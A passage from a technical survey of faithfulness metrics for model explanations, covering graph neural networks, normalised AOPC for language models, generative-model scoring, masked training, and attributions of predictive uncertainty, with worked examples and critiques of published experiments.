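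| Fidelity minus | Set all features to zero and delete all edges | Change in the probability of the predicted class |
| Robust fidelity minus | Delete a random subset of edges | Change in the probability of the predicted class |
| Probability of sufficiency | Multiply the elements by their relevance scores | Whether the predicted class stays the same |

Fidelity plus, robust fidelity plus and the probability of necessity make the corresponding changes inside the explanation, where a large response is good.

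Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for some networks and graphs, the same explanation can get the best score under one set of changes and the worst under another. They conclude that a faithfulness score has no clear meaning unless the evaluator reports which deletions produced it. Otherwise, a bank that certified its own explanations could choose the deletions that gave them the best scores.

Their experiment supports this less strongly than the proof does. They scored the explanations of three networks, LECI, GSAT and CIGA, on artificial graphs, using two versions of the test. The first version replaced the rest of the graph with parts of another graph and deleted random edges, and the second only deleted edges. On graphs like the training data, LECI scored higher than GSAT in the first version (81 to 78) but lower in the second (82 to 84). On a different kind of graph, CIGA scored higher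 than LECI in the first version (85 to 83) but lower in the second (86 to 88). These gaps are small compared with the variation between training runs, which reached 9 points.

### Irrelevant edges that cost nothing

Some graph metrics also fail to penalise explanations for including irrelevant edges. For example, suppose a one-layer graph neural network makes a prediction for the node at one end of a chain of 101 nodes. The only other node that can affect this prediction is its direct neighbour, so the right explanation is the single edge between them. An explanation that names all 100 edges is bad because 99 of them are irrelevant.

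Fidelity plus deletes the whole explanation. This cuts off the end node for both explanations, so they get the same score. Robust fidelity plus deletes each edge in the explanation with a fixed probability, say 30%. The one relevant edge is then deleted 30% of the time, however many irrelevant edges the explanation also contains.

Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting a fixed number of edges instead. Deleting one random edge from the explanation always removes the relevant edge from the short explanation, but removes it from the long one only 1% of the time. They set the number of deleted edges in proportion to the average graph size in the dataset, so it does not depend on the explanation or the particular graph.

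A test with GSAT compared explanations containing the top 30% and the top 90% of edges. Robust fidelity plus rose slightly from 18 to 21, which favours the padded 90% explanation, while the new metric fell from 54 to 34.

### Doubts about faithfulness as a goal

Azzolin and colleagues also question whether designers should always maximise the faithfulness of explanations. They call an explanation strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the output and every change inside it does. Injective networks, which never give two different neighbourhoods the same internal numbers, are good at telling graphs apart, but every element within reach affects their output.

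For these networks, the only strictly faithful explanation of a node's class is everything within reach of that node, and the only one for a graph's class is the whole graph. Either explanation would be the same whatever the network had learned, so it would be uninformative to the user.

The argument applies only to perfect faithfulness. Azzolin and colleagues note that one can accept some loss of faithfulness in return for a smaller explanation. Ordinary perturbation metrics already allow for this, since they measure how much the output changes instead of requiring no change. The proof is a good reason not to aim for a perfect score, but it doesn't justify abandoning these measurements.

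It also does not cover modular networks, in which one part selects a subgraph and another part classifies it. A small subgraph could in principle explain such a network's prediction perfectly, but in practice information about the rest of the graph leaks through to the classifier. GSAT, one such network, classified every graph in one artificial dataset correctly but scored only 35 out of 100 on Azzolin and colleagues' combined measure of sufficiency and necessity.

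Closing the leaks had mixed results. Forcing the selector to give irrelevant edges a score of exactly zero raised the faithfulness of another network, RAGE, from 33 to 46 on a set of molecules. The same change cut GSAT's accuracy on one artificial dataset from 92% to 53%, probably because exact zeros are hard to train with.

*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) found that the faithfulness of self-explainable graph neural networks (GNNs) was far from perfect and varied between datasets. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* describes a worse failure, in which a network classifies as accurately as possible but gives explanations unrelated to how it infers the labels. Most faithfulness metrics can fail to detect this.

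## Language models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Some classify texts, for example as positive or negative reviews, while others write text by repeatedly predicting the next token. Researchers often compare faithfulness scores between two language models, for example to show that a new training method makes explanations more faithful. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) argue that such comparisons can mislead because the best possible score differs between models. They found eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that compare models by AOPC, the average fall in the model's score as the evaluator removes features in ranked order.

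### Correct attributions with different scores

Their example uses two linear models with four on/off features:

$$f_1=0.2x_1+0.3x_2+0.1x_3+0.4x_4$$

$$f_2=0.1x_2+0.7x_3+0.2x_4$$

With every feature on, both models output 1, and the correct attribution for each is its list of weights. Removing features one at a time, from most to least important, lowers the output of $f_1$ by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, an average of 0.75. The output of $f_2$ falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, an average of 0.90. This average is the comprehensiveness of a whole ranking, and higher is better.

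For sufficiency, Edin and colleagues remove features starting with the least important and take the same average, so lower is better. The results are 0.50 for $f_1$ and 0.35 for $f_2$. Both attributions are perfect, but $f_2$ looks easier to explain on both measures only because it depends mostly on one feature.

Interactions between features also change the possible scores. Suppose a model outputs 0.7 if $x_1$ or $x_2$ is on, plus 0.3 if $x_3$ or $x_4$ is on. Removing $x_1$ alone changes nothing, because $x_2$ still supports the output. If the model needs both features of a pair, removing either one has the full effect. Trying every order of removal gives these limits:

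| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| $f_2$ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Either feature of a pair is enough | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| Both features of a pair are needed | 0.65 | 0.925 |

A comprehensiveness of 0.65 is the worst possible result for the last model and an impossibly good one for the model above it.

### Normalising by the limits

Edin and colleagues rescale each score by the limits for that model and input:

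$$\mathrm{NAOPC}=\frac{\mathrm{AOPC}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

The correct attributions for $f_1$ and $f_2$ now both get a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0. A raw score of 0.70 becomes 0.80 for $f_1$ but 0.64 for $f_2$.

The hard part is finding the limits. The words of a 12-word text can be removed in about 479 million orders. The result depends only on which words are missing, however, so the text has just 4,096 versions, and a program that stores the model's outputs can still find the exact limits. For a 50-word text, even this method is impractical.

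For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search to estimate the upper and lower limits of AOPC. To estimate the upper limit, the search tries removing each word and keeps the $B$ removals that lower the score most. It then extends each of these by every remaining word and again keeps the $B$ best, repeating until no words are left. A second search estimates the lower limit by keeping the removals that lower the score least. For $N$ words this takes about $BN^2$ runs of the model, compared with $N$ for ordinary AOPC. With $B=5$ on BERT, a model with 110 million parameters, a text of 100 words took about a minute and a text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. An evaluator can reuse the limits for every attribution method tested on the same model and data.

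A narrow beam can miss the limit when words matter only in combination. In the model where either feature of a pair is enough, no single removal changes the output, so a search with $B=1$ may remove $x_3$ first instead of $x_1$. If so, it removes $x_4$ next and ends with an upper limit of 0.40 instead of 0.60. Edin and colleagues suspect that interactions of this kind explain why models trained on AG-News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, needed a beam of 1,000. At the typical length of 37 words, a beam of that size takes about 1.4 million model runs per article.

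### How normalising changes the rankings

The experiment covered twelve models built on four architectures (BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2). Each model was trained on one of five datasets: Yelp reviews, IMDB film reviews, SST2 film-review sentences, AG-News, or SNLI, where the task is to classify the logical relation between two sentences. The eight attribution methods were LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input, DeepLIFT, attention weights and DecompX, which tracks each token's contribution through every layer of the network.

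On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit on the score was around 0.3 for the RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for the BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

The next table compares rankings before and after normalisation using Kendall's rank correlation, where 1 means that the order stayed the same.

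| Dataset | Comprehensiveness: models | Comprehensiveness: methods | Sufficiency: models | Sufficiency: methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Normalising generally changes the ranking of models more than the ranking of methods. Edin and colleagues say this holds for every dataset, but sufficiency on SNLI is an exception. The most striking correlation, 0.25 for AG-News, comes from a comparison of only three models, where swapping two adjacent models lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.33. The low sufficiency correlations for Yelp and SST2 are firmer evidence because they compare six models trained on reviews.

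The method rankings are stable partly because, for one text and one model, normalising subtracts the same number from every method's score and divides by the same range, which cannot change their order. The order can change only when scores are averaged over many texts, because normalising gives more weight to texts with a narrow range. An evaluator who compares methods on a single model can usually skip normalising.

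Large differences between models remained after normalisation. On Yelp, DecompX had a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for BERT and 0.44 for RoBERTa, both trained on IMDB. Edin and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa's computation fits the simplifying assumptions of attribution methods less well, but they did not test this.

### What normalisation leaves unsolved

Normalised scores still depend on how confident the model is when they are measured in probability. Suppose a classifier's log-odds are −1 without three words, which add 4, 2 and 1. An explanation wrongly ranks the word worth 2 first and the word worth 4 second. Its normalised comprehensiveness is 0.82 in probability, but falls to 0.68 when all the log-odds are divided by 3, the correction for overconfidence described earlier. In log-odds, the score is 0.67 with or without the correction, which is a good reason to use log-odds when comparing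 classifiers.

*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) studies how removing attention layers affects a model's calibration and the faithfulness of its LIME and Kernel SHAP explanations, which it measures with comprehensiveness and sufficiency. When a study alters a model in this way, the raw scores can change even if the explanations are just as accurate as before, because the model's confidence or the number of words it relies on may have changed.

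When comprehensiveness and sufficiency conflict, normalising the scores also does not show which ranking is right. In the model where either feature of a pair is enough, comprehensiveness is best only when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the top two, because only removing both causes the large fall. Sufficiency is best only when the top two include one feature from each pair, because those two alone keep the full output, so no ranking can have a perfect normalised score on both.

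Finally, the beam search runs the model on the same unusual inputs as the original test. If masking text distorts a model's output, the limits will include that distortion. Edin and colleagues replaced removed words with the mask token that BERT and related models learned in training. GPT-2 has no mask token, so they used its end-of-text token instead, and GPT-2's comprehensiveness and sufficiency were similar. They suspect that end-of-text tokens in the middle of a sentence changed the output even when the words they replaced were unimportant.

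### The model score for generated text

A classifier returns one probability for the class being explained, but a model that writes a summary returns a sequence of tokens. The usual solution is to keep the original output fixed and measure how probable it is after a change to the input. The model does not write anything new. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, average the log-probability over the $\ell$ tokens of the original output $y$:

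$$s(x)=\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the output tokens before position $t$. With a single output token, the formula reduces to the log-probability of a class.

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and deleting a sentence from the prompt lowers the middle one to 0.1. The answer's mean log-probability falls by 0.69. If the answer had 100 tokens and only that one changed, the mean would fall by 0.02, even if the token were the word "not". Averaging keeps long and short outputs on the same scale, but it can hide a change in the one word that matters. It also complicates comparisons between models, because two models may split the same answer into different numbers of tokens.

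*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) calculates comprehensiveness and sufficiency from the log-probability of the answer. It masks one to five tokens in short contexts and 1% to 5% of the tokens in long ones.

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which explains the written reasoning of models that take both images and text, raises $e$ to the power of the average log-probability to get a number between 0 and 1. It then rescales each deletion curve so that the original input scores 1 and the fully altered input scores 0. This takes less computation than finding the limits of AOPC, but it does not make models comparable. The outputs of $f_1$ and $f_2$ already run from 1 to 0, so their comprehensiveness would still be 0.75 and 0.90. The paper also replaces each point on the deletion curve with the lowest value so far, so a single odd input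 that happens to score very low improves the result for the rest of the curve.

Many commercial models return only text. For these, Monteiro Paes and colleagues generate a new output and use a second model to compare its meaning with the original's. They found that some similarity measures produced explanations close to those based on log-probabilities. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) instead uses a second model to check whether the new text implies the original sentence, and averages over three random seeds. The result then depends on the second model's output as well as on the model being explained.

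Generative models can also answer from memory. If someone deletes a passage that gives the capital of France, the model will probably still answer "Paris". *Sentence-Level Attribution* found that removing the selected sentences had a limited effect for every attribution method, which it attributes to memorised knowledge. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that perturbation tests are unreliable for large language models, both for this reason and because unnatural text can trigger other behaviour, such as a refusal to answer.

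The objection is strongest against comprehensiveness. A model that can get the answer from either its training or the passage resembles the earlier model in which either of two features is enough. It may have used the passage to produce the original answer even though it could have answered without it. The test correctly shows that the answer does not depend on the passage, but it cannot show whether the model used it.

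### Keeping the same amount of text

Removing whole words also ignores the size of the attributions, since only their order matters. An alternative is to keep each word at random, with a probability equal to its attribution, and to set the numbers that represent the other words to zero. The evaluator then compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after, across the whole vocabulary, using the Hellinger distance:

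$$H(p,p')=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_i\big(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{p'_i}\big)^2}$$

This is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. For sufficiency, the evaluator keeps the words with high attributions and measures how much of the original prediction remains. For comprehensiveness, the evaluator is more likely to remove those words and measures how much the prediction changes. Both scores are relative to the change caused by setting every word to zero, and higher is better.

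*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies a flaw in this procedure. A method that assigns larger attribution values keeps more words, so it gets a better sufficiency score whether or not those values are right. On IMDB reviews, random attributions scored better than every established method in the comparison. They kept 80 words on average and scored 0.132, while DeepLIFT kept 20 and scored 0.087.

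Their correction raises every attribution $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average probability of keeping a word equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

Suppose one method gives four words attributions of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives their squares, 0.81, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01. The first keeps 1.7 words on average and the second 1.11. With $\pi=0.425$, the correction leaves the first list unchanged and takes the square root of the second, so the two lists become identical. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the curve. For longer outputs, they run the test at every fifth generated token and average the results.

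Huang and Chan tested the metric on Mistral with 7 billion parameters and on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion. The tasks were three kinds of classification, questions about stories, and biographies. The table gives the averages for the largest model. Value Zeroing is a form of occlusion inside the network, and Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention.

| Attribution | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
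|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Gradient | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.593 | 0.378 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.590 | 0.370 |
| Random | 0.510 | 0.377 |

Random attributions come last on sufficiency here, as they should, and on both smaller models. On comprehensiveness, they still beat three real methods here and at least two on each smaller model. Either many attributions are poor guides to what the model needs, or comprehensiveness cannot separate good attributions from bad ones. Huang and Chan report that, in the example they plot, attributions beat random ones only when $\pi$ is above about 0.5. They do not know whether the cause is bad rankings or the model's need for context.

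Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on all three models, but there are two reasons for caution. Huang and Chan tried several layer counts for it on each model and dataset and kept the one that did best on these same metrics, while the other methods mostly ran with default settings. On one of the smaller models, its lead came entirely from a set of yes-or-no questions on which scores ran as high as 2.4, while scores on the other four tasks stayed below 1. Without those questions, Value Zeroing would have had the highest average (0.57 against 0.55).

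A score above 1 means that removing some of the words changed the prediction more than removing all of them. Such a score is hard to interpret as evidence that the removed words are important, and it suggests that partly erased text can still distort the model's predictions. Huang and Chan acknowledge that erasing words this way may create unnatural inputs.

### Training on masked text

Another approach is to train the model on masked text, so that masked inputs resemble its training data. Models such as BERT and RoBERTa learn by restoring masked tokens, but their training usually masks only 12% or 15% of a text, while a faithfulness test may mask up to 100%. The models may also lose their ability to handle masks during fine-tuning for a particular task.

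In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) changed this last stage of training. They hid a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in half of the examples in each batch. They left the other half intact so that the model would still perform well on ordinary text. The model that learns to handle masks is the one people will use, whereas the image test of Zheng and colleagues, described in the previous section, adapts a copy of the network.

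The evaluator masks the most important 10% of tokens, recomputes the explanation for the remaining tokens, masks another 10%, and repeats this until every token is masked. Recomputing matters when a review contains both "great" and "excellent", because "excellent" may become important only after "great" is masked. The explanation counts as faithful if the model performs worse with these masks than with random ones.

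Madsen, Reddy and Chandar also check whether the masked texts are familiar to the model. They record the model's activations on randomly masked validation texts, then test statistically whether texts masked by an explanation produce unusual activations. Across 16 datasets and two sizes of RoBERTa, methods that hide tokens were generally more faithful than gradient methods. This may be partly because the test also hides tokens. The approach requires control over training, so it cannot evaluate a model that someone else has already finished training.

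*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a model's main training. The paper's model, Steerling-8B from Guide Labs, has 8 billion parameters and generates text by filling in hidden tokens. During training, each block of text has its own random share of tokens hidden, so the model constantly processes text with gaps. Its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

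They set two conditions for a faithful attribution. Its numbers must predict how the output changes when someone alters the input, and the altered inputs must be of a kind used in the model's training. Masked training meets the second condition for tests that hide tokens. The first still needs to be measured, and none of the paper's four interpretability metrics measures it for input tokens. All four concern "concepts", the human-readable topics that the model uses internally.

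Steerling-8B's attribution method also does not match its training. The model uses Integrated Gradients to explain its outputs, with the mask token as the reference input. Training used only mask tokens and real tokens, never a blend of the two, although Madsen, Ismail and colleagues describe the line from the mask token to the real token as a path of states the model was trained on. Masking one token at a time and measuring the change in the output would fit the training better.

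### Attributions tested by steering

An evaluator can also change the model's internal activity instead of the text. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 Small in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the numbers in one layer as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Their list had 32,768 features, many of which may correspond to recognisable ideas.

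They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film-review sentence was positive. The probes were a logistic regression and a neural network with 32 hidden units. They explained both with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, using each feature's average over 100 training sentences as the baseline. To test the attributions, they increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded the change in how likely "wonderful" was, relative to "awful", as the next word.

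The table shows how well the attributions of 116 features, averaged over 2,000 sentences, matched the measured effects. "Size" compares absolute values, and "direction" also considers the sign.

| Probe | Attribution | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP and both gradient methods | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Neural | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Neural | Integrated Gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
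| Neural | Gradient × Input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

On the neural probe, the three methods agreed with one another much better (0.42 to 0.80) than with the effects of steering. Xie and Al-Moubayed rightly conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence of faithfulness. However, the low correlations with steering are not evidence that the attributions are wrong, because the attributions explain the probe, while steering measures effects on GPT-2. For the linear probe, all three methods give the exact contributions $w_j(x_j-\mu_j)$, where $\mu_j$ is the feature's average in the training sentences. The correlation of only 0.256 with steering must therefore come from differences between the probe and GPT-2, or from the steering test.

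The poor results for direction have a simpler cause. Averaging the linear probe's contributions over many sentences gives

$$\Phi_j=w_j(\bar{x}_j-\mu_j)$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average in the 2,000 test sentences. Both averages come from random samples of the same dataset, so their difference should be close to zero, with a sign that depends on chance. Its direction could hardly have matched anything. The probe weights keep their sign, which explains why they did so much better. When Xie and Al-Moubayed explained 100 sentences separately and switched off one active feature at a time, the correlation for direction was positive but weak, at 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural one.

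SHAP's correlations for size are almost equal for the neural and linear probes, so the experiment gives no evidence that the neural probe is harder to explain. The results are also fragile. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the experiment with ten random selections of 20 features, none of the 150 correlations remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

They also tested SHAP on sentences with known edits. When they added a phrase such as "it was wonderful", SHAP distinguished the features that had changed from other features with a score of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the score was 0.520. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another possible reason is that SHAP gives almost no credit to a feature that has become inactive, because most of these features are inactive most of the time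 and so its value is close to usual.

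## Models that predict a distribution

Some models return a probability distribution instead of a single value. A house price forecast might have a mean of 300,000 and a standard deviation of 20,000. An analyst can ask why the forecast is so high or why it is so uncertain, and the answers may involve different features.

A Gaussian process starts from all functions of a given smoothness and gives more weight to those that fit the training records. At a new input, the weighted average of these functions is the mean prediction and their spread is the variance. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its parameters instead of one fixed value for each. Researchers usually approximate this distribution by training several networks separately (an ensemble) or by switching off random units each time the network runs (Monte Carlo dropout). The spread of predictions across these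 networks or runs measures the uncertainty.

### Choosing what to score

Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, give an example with two features between 0 and 1. The predicted quantity follows a normal distribution whose mean is feature $x$ and whose standard deviation is feature $z$. Suppose both are 0.9, and the evaluator removes a feature by setting it to its average of 0.5:

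| Model score | Original | Change when $x$ goes | Change when $z$ goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.90 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Variance | 0.81 | 0 | −0.56 |
| Entropy | 1.31 | 0 | −0.59 |
| 95% quantile | 2.38 | −0.40 | −0.66 |
| 5% quantile | −0.58 | −0.40 | +0.66 |

Entropy also measures how spread out a distribution is. An explanation of the variance that names only $z$ is correct, but its comprehensiveness is zero if the evaluator measures the mean. Even two quantiles need separate explanations, because $z$ raises one and lowers the other.

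Sometimes the same features drive both the mean and the variance, but an evaluator can't assume this. *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026) applied Integrated Gradients separately to a network's predicted mean and to the logarithm of its variance, and the same gyroscope axis ranked highest for both.

The evaluator also has to choose a type of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. Suppose two networks in an ensemble both give a class a probability of 0.5. The average prediction has an entropy of 0.69, all of it aleatoric. If one network instead gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average prediction and its entropy stay the same, but the networks' own entropies average 0.33. The remaining 0.37 is epistemic, because it comes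 from their disagreement. *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2017) was an early attempt to find the features behind each type.

### Why unusual inputs confound the test

Take a Gaussian process with two features, no measurement noise and a single training record, at the origin with label 0. Its kernel, which sets how closely the function's values at two inputs are related, is the squared exponential $k(x,x')=\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2)$. The mean prediction is 0 everywhere, and the variance is

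$$\sigma^2(x)=1-k(x,0)^2=1-\exp(-x_1^2-x_2^2)$$

Moving either feature from 0 to 1 leaves the mean at 0 but raises the variance from 0 to 0.63. The formula contains no labels, so with this kernel the variance would rise in the same way even if one feature had nothing to do with the predicted quantity. (Fitting the kernel to more data can weaken the effect of an irrelevant feature.)

The prediction at (1, 0) is uncertain, with a variance of 0.63. Only feature 1 differs from the training record, so feature 1 is the correct explanation. Setting it to 0 removes all the uncertainty. But replacing feature 1 with 2 raises the variance to 0.98, and replacing feature 2 with 2 raises it to 0.99. A metric that ignores the direction of the change, as PGI does, would therefore give the wrong feature a slightly higher score (0.36 against 0.35).

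Replacing features with their averages can also be misleading. Suppose there are two training records, at (−2, −2) and (2, 2), and the input is (2, 3). The variance is again 0.63, this time because feature 2 is too high. Setting feature 2 to its average of 0 raises the variance to 0.98, because no training record is near (2, 0). Conditional resampling would instead draw a value for feature 2 that normally occurs when feature 1 is 2. That value is 2, which would reduce the variance to 0. This method needs a model of how the features are distributed. Naive Bayes has such a model within each class, but a Gaussian process does not.

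### Blurring the uncertain pixels

Several studies of image classifiers use perturbation metrics. They blur the pixels that supposedly cause the uncertainty and check whether the uncertainty falls. In *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021) explained the entropy of predictions by integrating gradients along a path of realistic images generated by a second network. At the 5% point of the blurring curve for handwritten digits, blurring the pixels their method identified had removed 87% of the entropy, compared with 51% for ordinary Integrated Gradients, 32% for Kernel SHAP and 2% for LIME.

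These results depend on the strength of the blur. Perez and colleagues found that a strong blur produced images far from the training data and lowered every method's scores. They therefore tuned the blur for each task and describe their results as the best measured performance.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*, used a similar test on ensembles. They tested only explanations of epistemic uncertainty, because blurring is likely to increase aleatoric uncertainty, and they reported medians because some blurred images may be out-of-distribution. With their method, blurring up to 2% or 5% of the pixels reduced the uncertainty by an average of 61% across four datasets, compared with 58% for Blur IG, which integrates gradients over blurred copies of the image. Blur IG did best on three of the four datasets at the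 5% limit, perhaps because it uses the same kind of change as the test.

Both studies score the largest reduction reached so far:

$$R(i)=\max_{r\leq i}\left[1-\frac{U(x_r)}{U(x)}\right]$$

Here $U$ is the uncertainty and $x_r$ is the image with $r$ pixels blurred. If blurring the first pixel lowers the uncertainty by 10% and blurring the next fifty doubles it, the score is still 0.10. The metric therefore does not reflect the increases in uncertainty that would show the blurred images had become unfamiliar to the model.

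### Tests with a known source of uncertainty

Watson and colleagues used no perturbation metric. They compute Shapley values for entropy, with the value of a set of known features defined as

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[H(Y\mid X)\;\big|\;X_S=x_S\big]$$

where $H(Y\mid X)$ is the entropy of the model's prediction. They tested the method on data for which they knew the source of the uncertainty. In one experiment with ten features, the first five determined the variance and the last five determined the mean. They trained one XGBoost model to predict the mean and another to predict the variance, using 2,000 records. For each model, the Shapley values of the five irrelevant features clustered around zero. In a harder version with 5,000 records and half of the feature values missing, the ranking separated relevant from irrelevant features with a score of 0.682, where 0.5 is chance.

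This is good evidence that the method can separate the two kinds of influence. However, as in the tree experiments of Ayad and colleagues, the correct answer comes from the rule that generated the data, not from the trained models.

Watson and colleagues also added noise to one feature in the test records of four real datasets, and the method gave that feature large attributions. Like a perturbation metric, this experiment changes the input, but it measures the change in the explanation rather than in the model's output.

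For a few uncertainty estimates, an evaluator can read the ground truth for an explanation from the formula. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) estimates uncertainty by combining the errors made in reconstructing each feature of a record, so those errors give each feature's contribution.

### When the explanation itself is uncertain

A model's prediction can be fairly certain while its explanation is not. Suppose a Bayesian linear model computes $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. The two features usually rise together in the training data, so the data determine the sum of the weights better than either weight alone. Each weight has a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is −0.9. At the input (1, 1), with zero as the reference value, the attributions are $w_1$ and $w_2$, so each has a variance of 1, but the prediction is their sum and has a variance of only $1+1-2\times0.9=0.2$.

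*Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) shows how, in Bayesian linear regression, uncertain weights give each attribution a normal distribution. It obtains similar results for Gaussian processes with Integrated Gradients.

Explaining the variance of the prediction requires a different calculation. With either feature alone, the variance is 1, and adding the other feature lowers it by 0.8. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of (1 − 0.8)/2 = 0.1. So the variance of each explanation is 1, while the explanation of the variance is 0.1 for each feature. Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (2023), in *Explaining the Uncertain*, proved that the two generally differ:

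$$\mathrm{Var}[\phi(\nu)]\neq\phi(\mathrm{Var}[\nu])$$

Here $\nu$ gives the uncertain value of each feature subset, and $\phi$ computes the Shapley values. GP-SHAP returns a normal distribution over Shapley values for each prediction of a Gaussian process. An extension also accounts for the error from sampling only some of the feature subsets.

Chau and colleagues illustrated the method with examples and did not use a perturbation metric. On California house prices, the uncertainty of the attributions differed between features and generally shrank when the model was trained on all the data instead of a quarter of it. For one tumour in a dataset of 569 breast cancer cases, two features had similar average attributions, but one attribution was much more uncertain. These results are reasonable, but they do not show whether the intervals have the right width. In a third experiment, on 442 diabetes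 patients, a related method predicted withheld Shapley values more accurately than a random forest or a neural network did. This shows that explanations can be predicted, but it does not show whether they are faithful.

*Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for computing Shapley values for Gaussian processes that are sums of separate functions, one for each feature or group of features. The method divides each function's value equally among its features. It needs no sampling, and its running time grows with the square of the number of features instead of exponentially.

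An evaluator could test such explanations with a perturbation metric. The average of the Shapley values is the ordinary SHAP explanation of the mean prediction, so the evaluator can score it on that prediction. To test their spread, the evaluator could draw functions from the Gaussian process and score each function's attribution on that function.

### Many networks, many explanations

Different versions of a Bayesian neural network can reach the same answer for different reasons. In an example from *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026), an electrical signal contains both a flicker and a sag in voltage. Three versions of a network classify it correctly, but their explanations differ on whether the flicker, the sag or both led to that classification.

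Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, summarise such explanations by taking percentiles for each pixel. The 5th percentile keeps pixels that are relevant in nearly all versions, and the 95th also includes pixels that are relevant in only a few. They tested the maps by localisation, meaning whether the attributions fall on the object in the picture. For an ensemble of 100 networks and 10,000 pictures of digits on random backgrounds, the 5th percentile put over 99.9% of its positive attribution on the digit, compared with 94% for the average map and 77% for the 95th percentile. The order was reversed on a second measure, which is higher when the map covers more of the digit. The 5th percentile scored 0.16, the average map 0.50 and the 95th percentile 0.88. Much of this follows from the definitions, since a pixel's attribution never falls as the percentile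 rises.

Localisation makes sense for this dataset because the random backgrounds contain no information about the digit. On other data, it can measure plausibility instead of faithfulness. Bykov and colleagues describe a network that recognised horses partly from a watermark, which remained relevant even at the 5th percentile. A localisation test would penalise the explanation for highlighting the watermark, even though the network used it.

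Uncertain predictions may also have less useful explanations. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added pure-noise features to its datasets and found that SHAP assigned them a larger share of the attribution when epistemic uncertainty was high. The explanations may still have been faithful, because the models may have used the noise.

Sarpong and Commey regard the treatment of uncertainty in attributions as an open problem, including whether an attribution should be a distribution.

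### From disagreement to an explanation of variance

Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, use the disagreement between explanations to explain the variance of an ensemble's predictions. If each network's attributions add up to its prediction, then

$$s^2=\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{Cov}_m(\phi_i,\phi_j)$$

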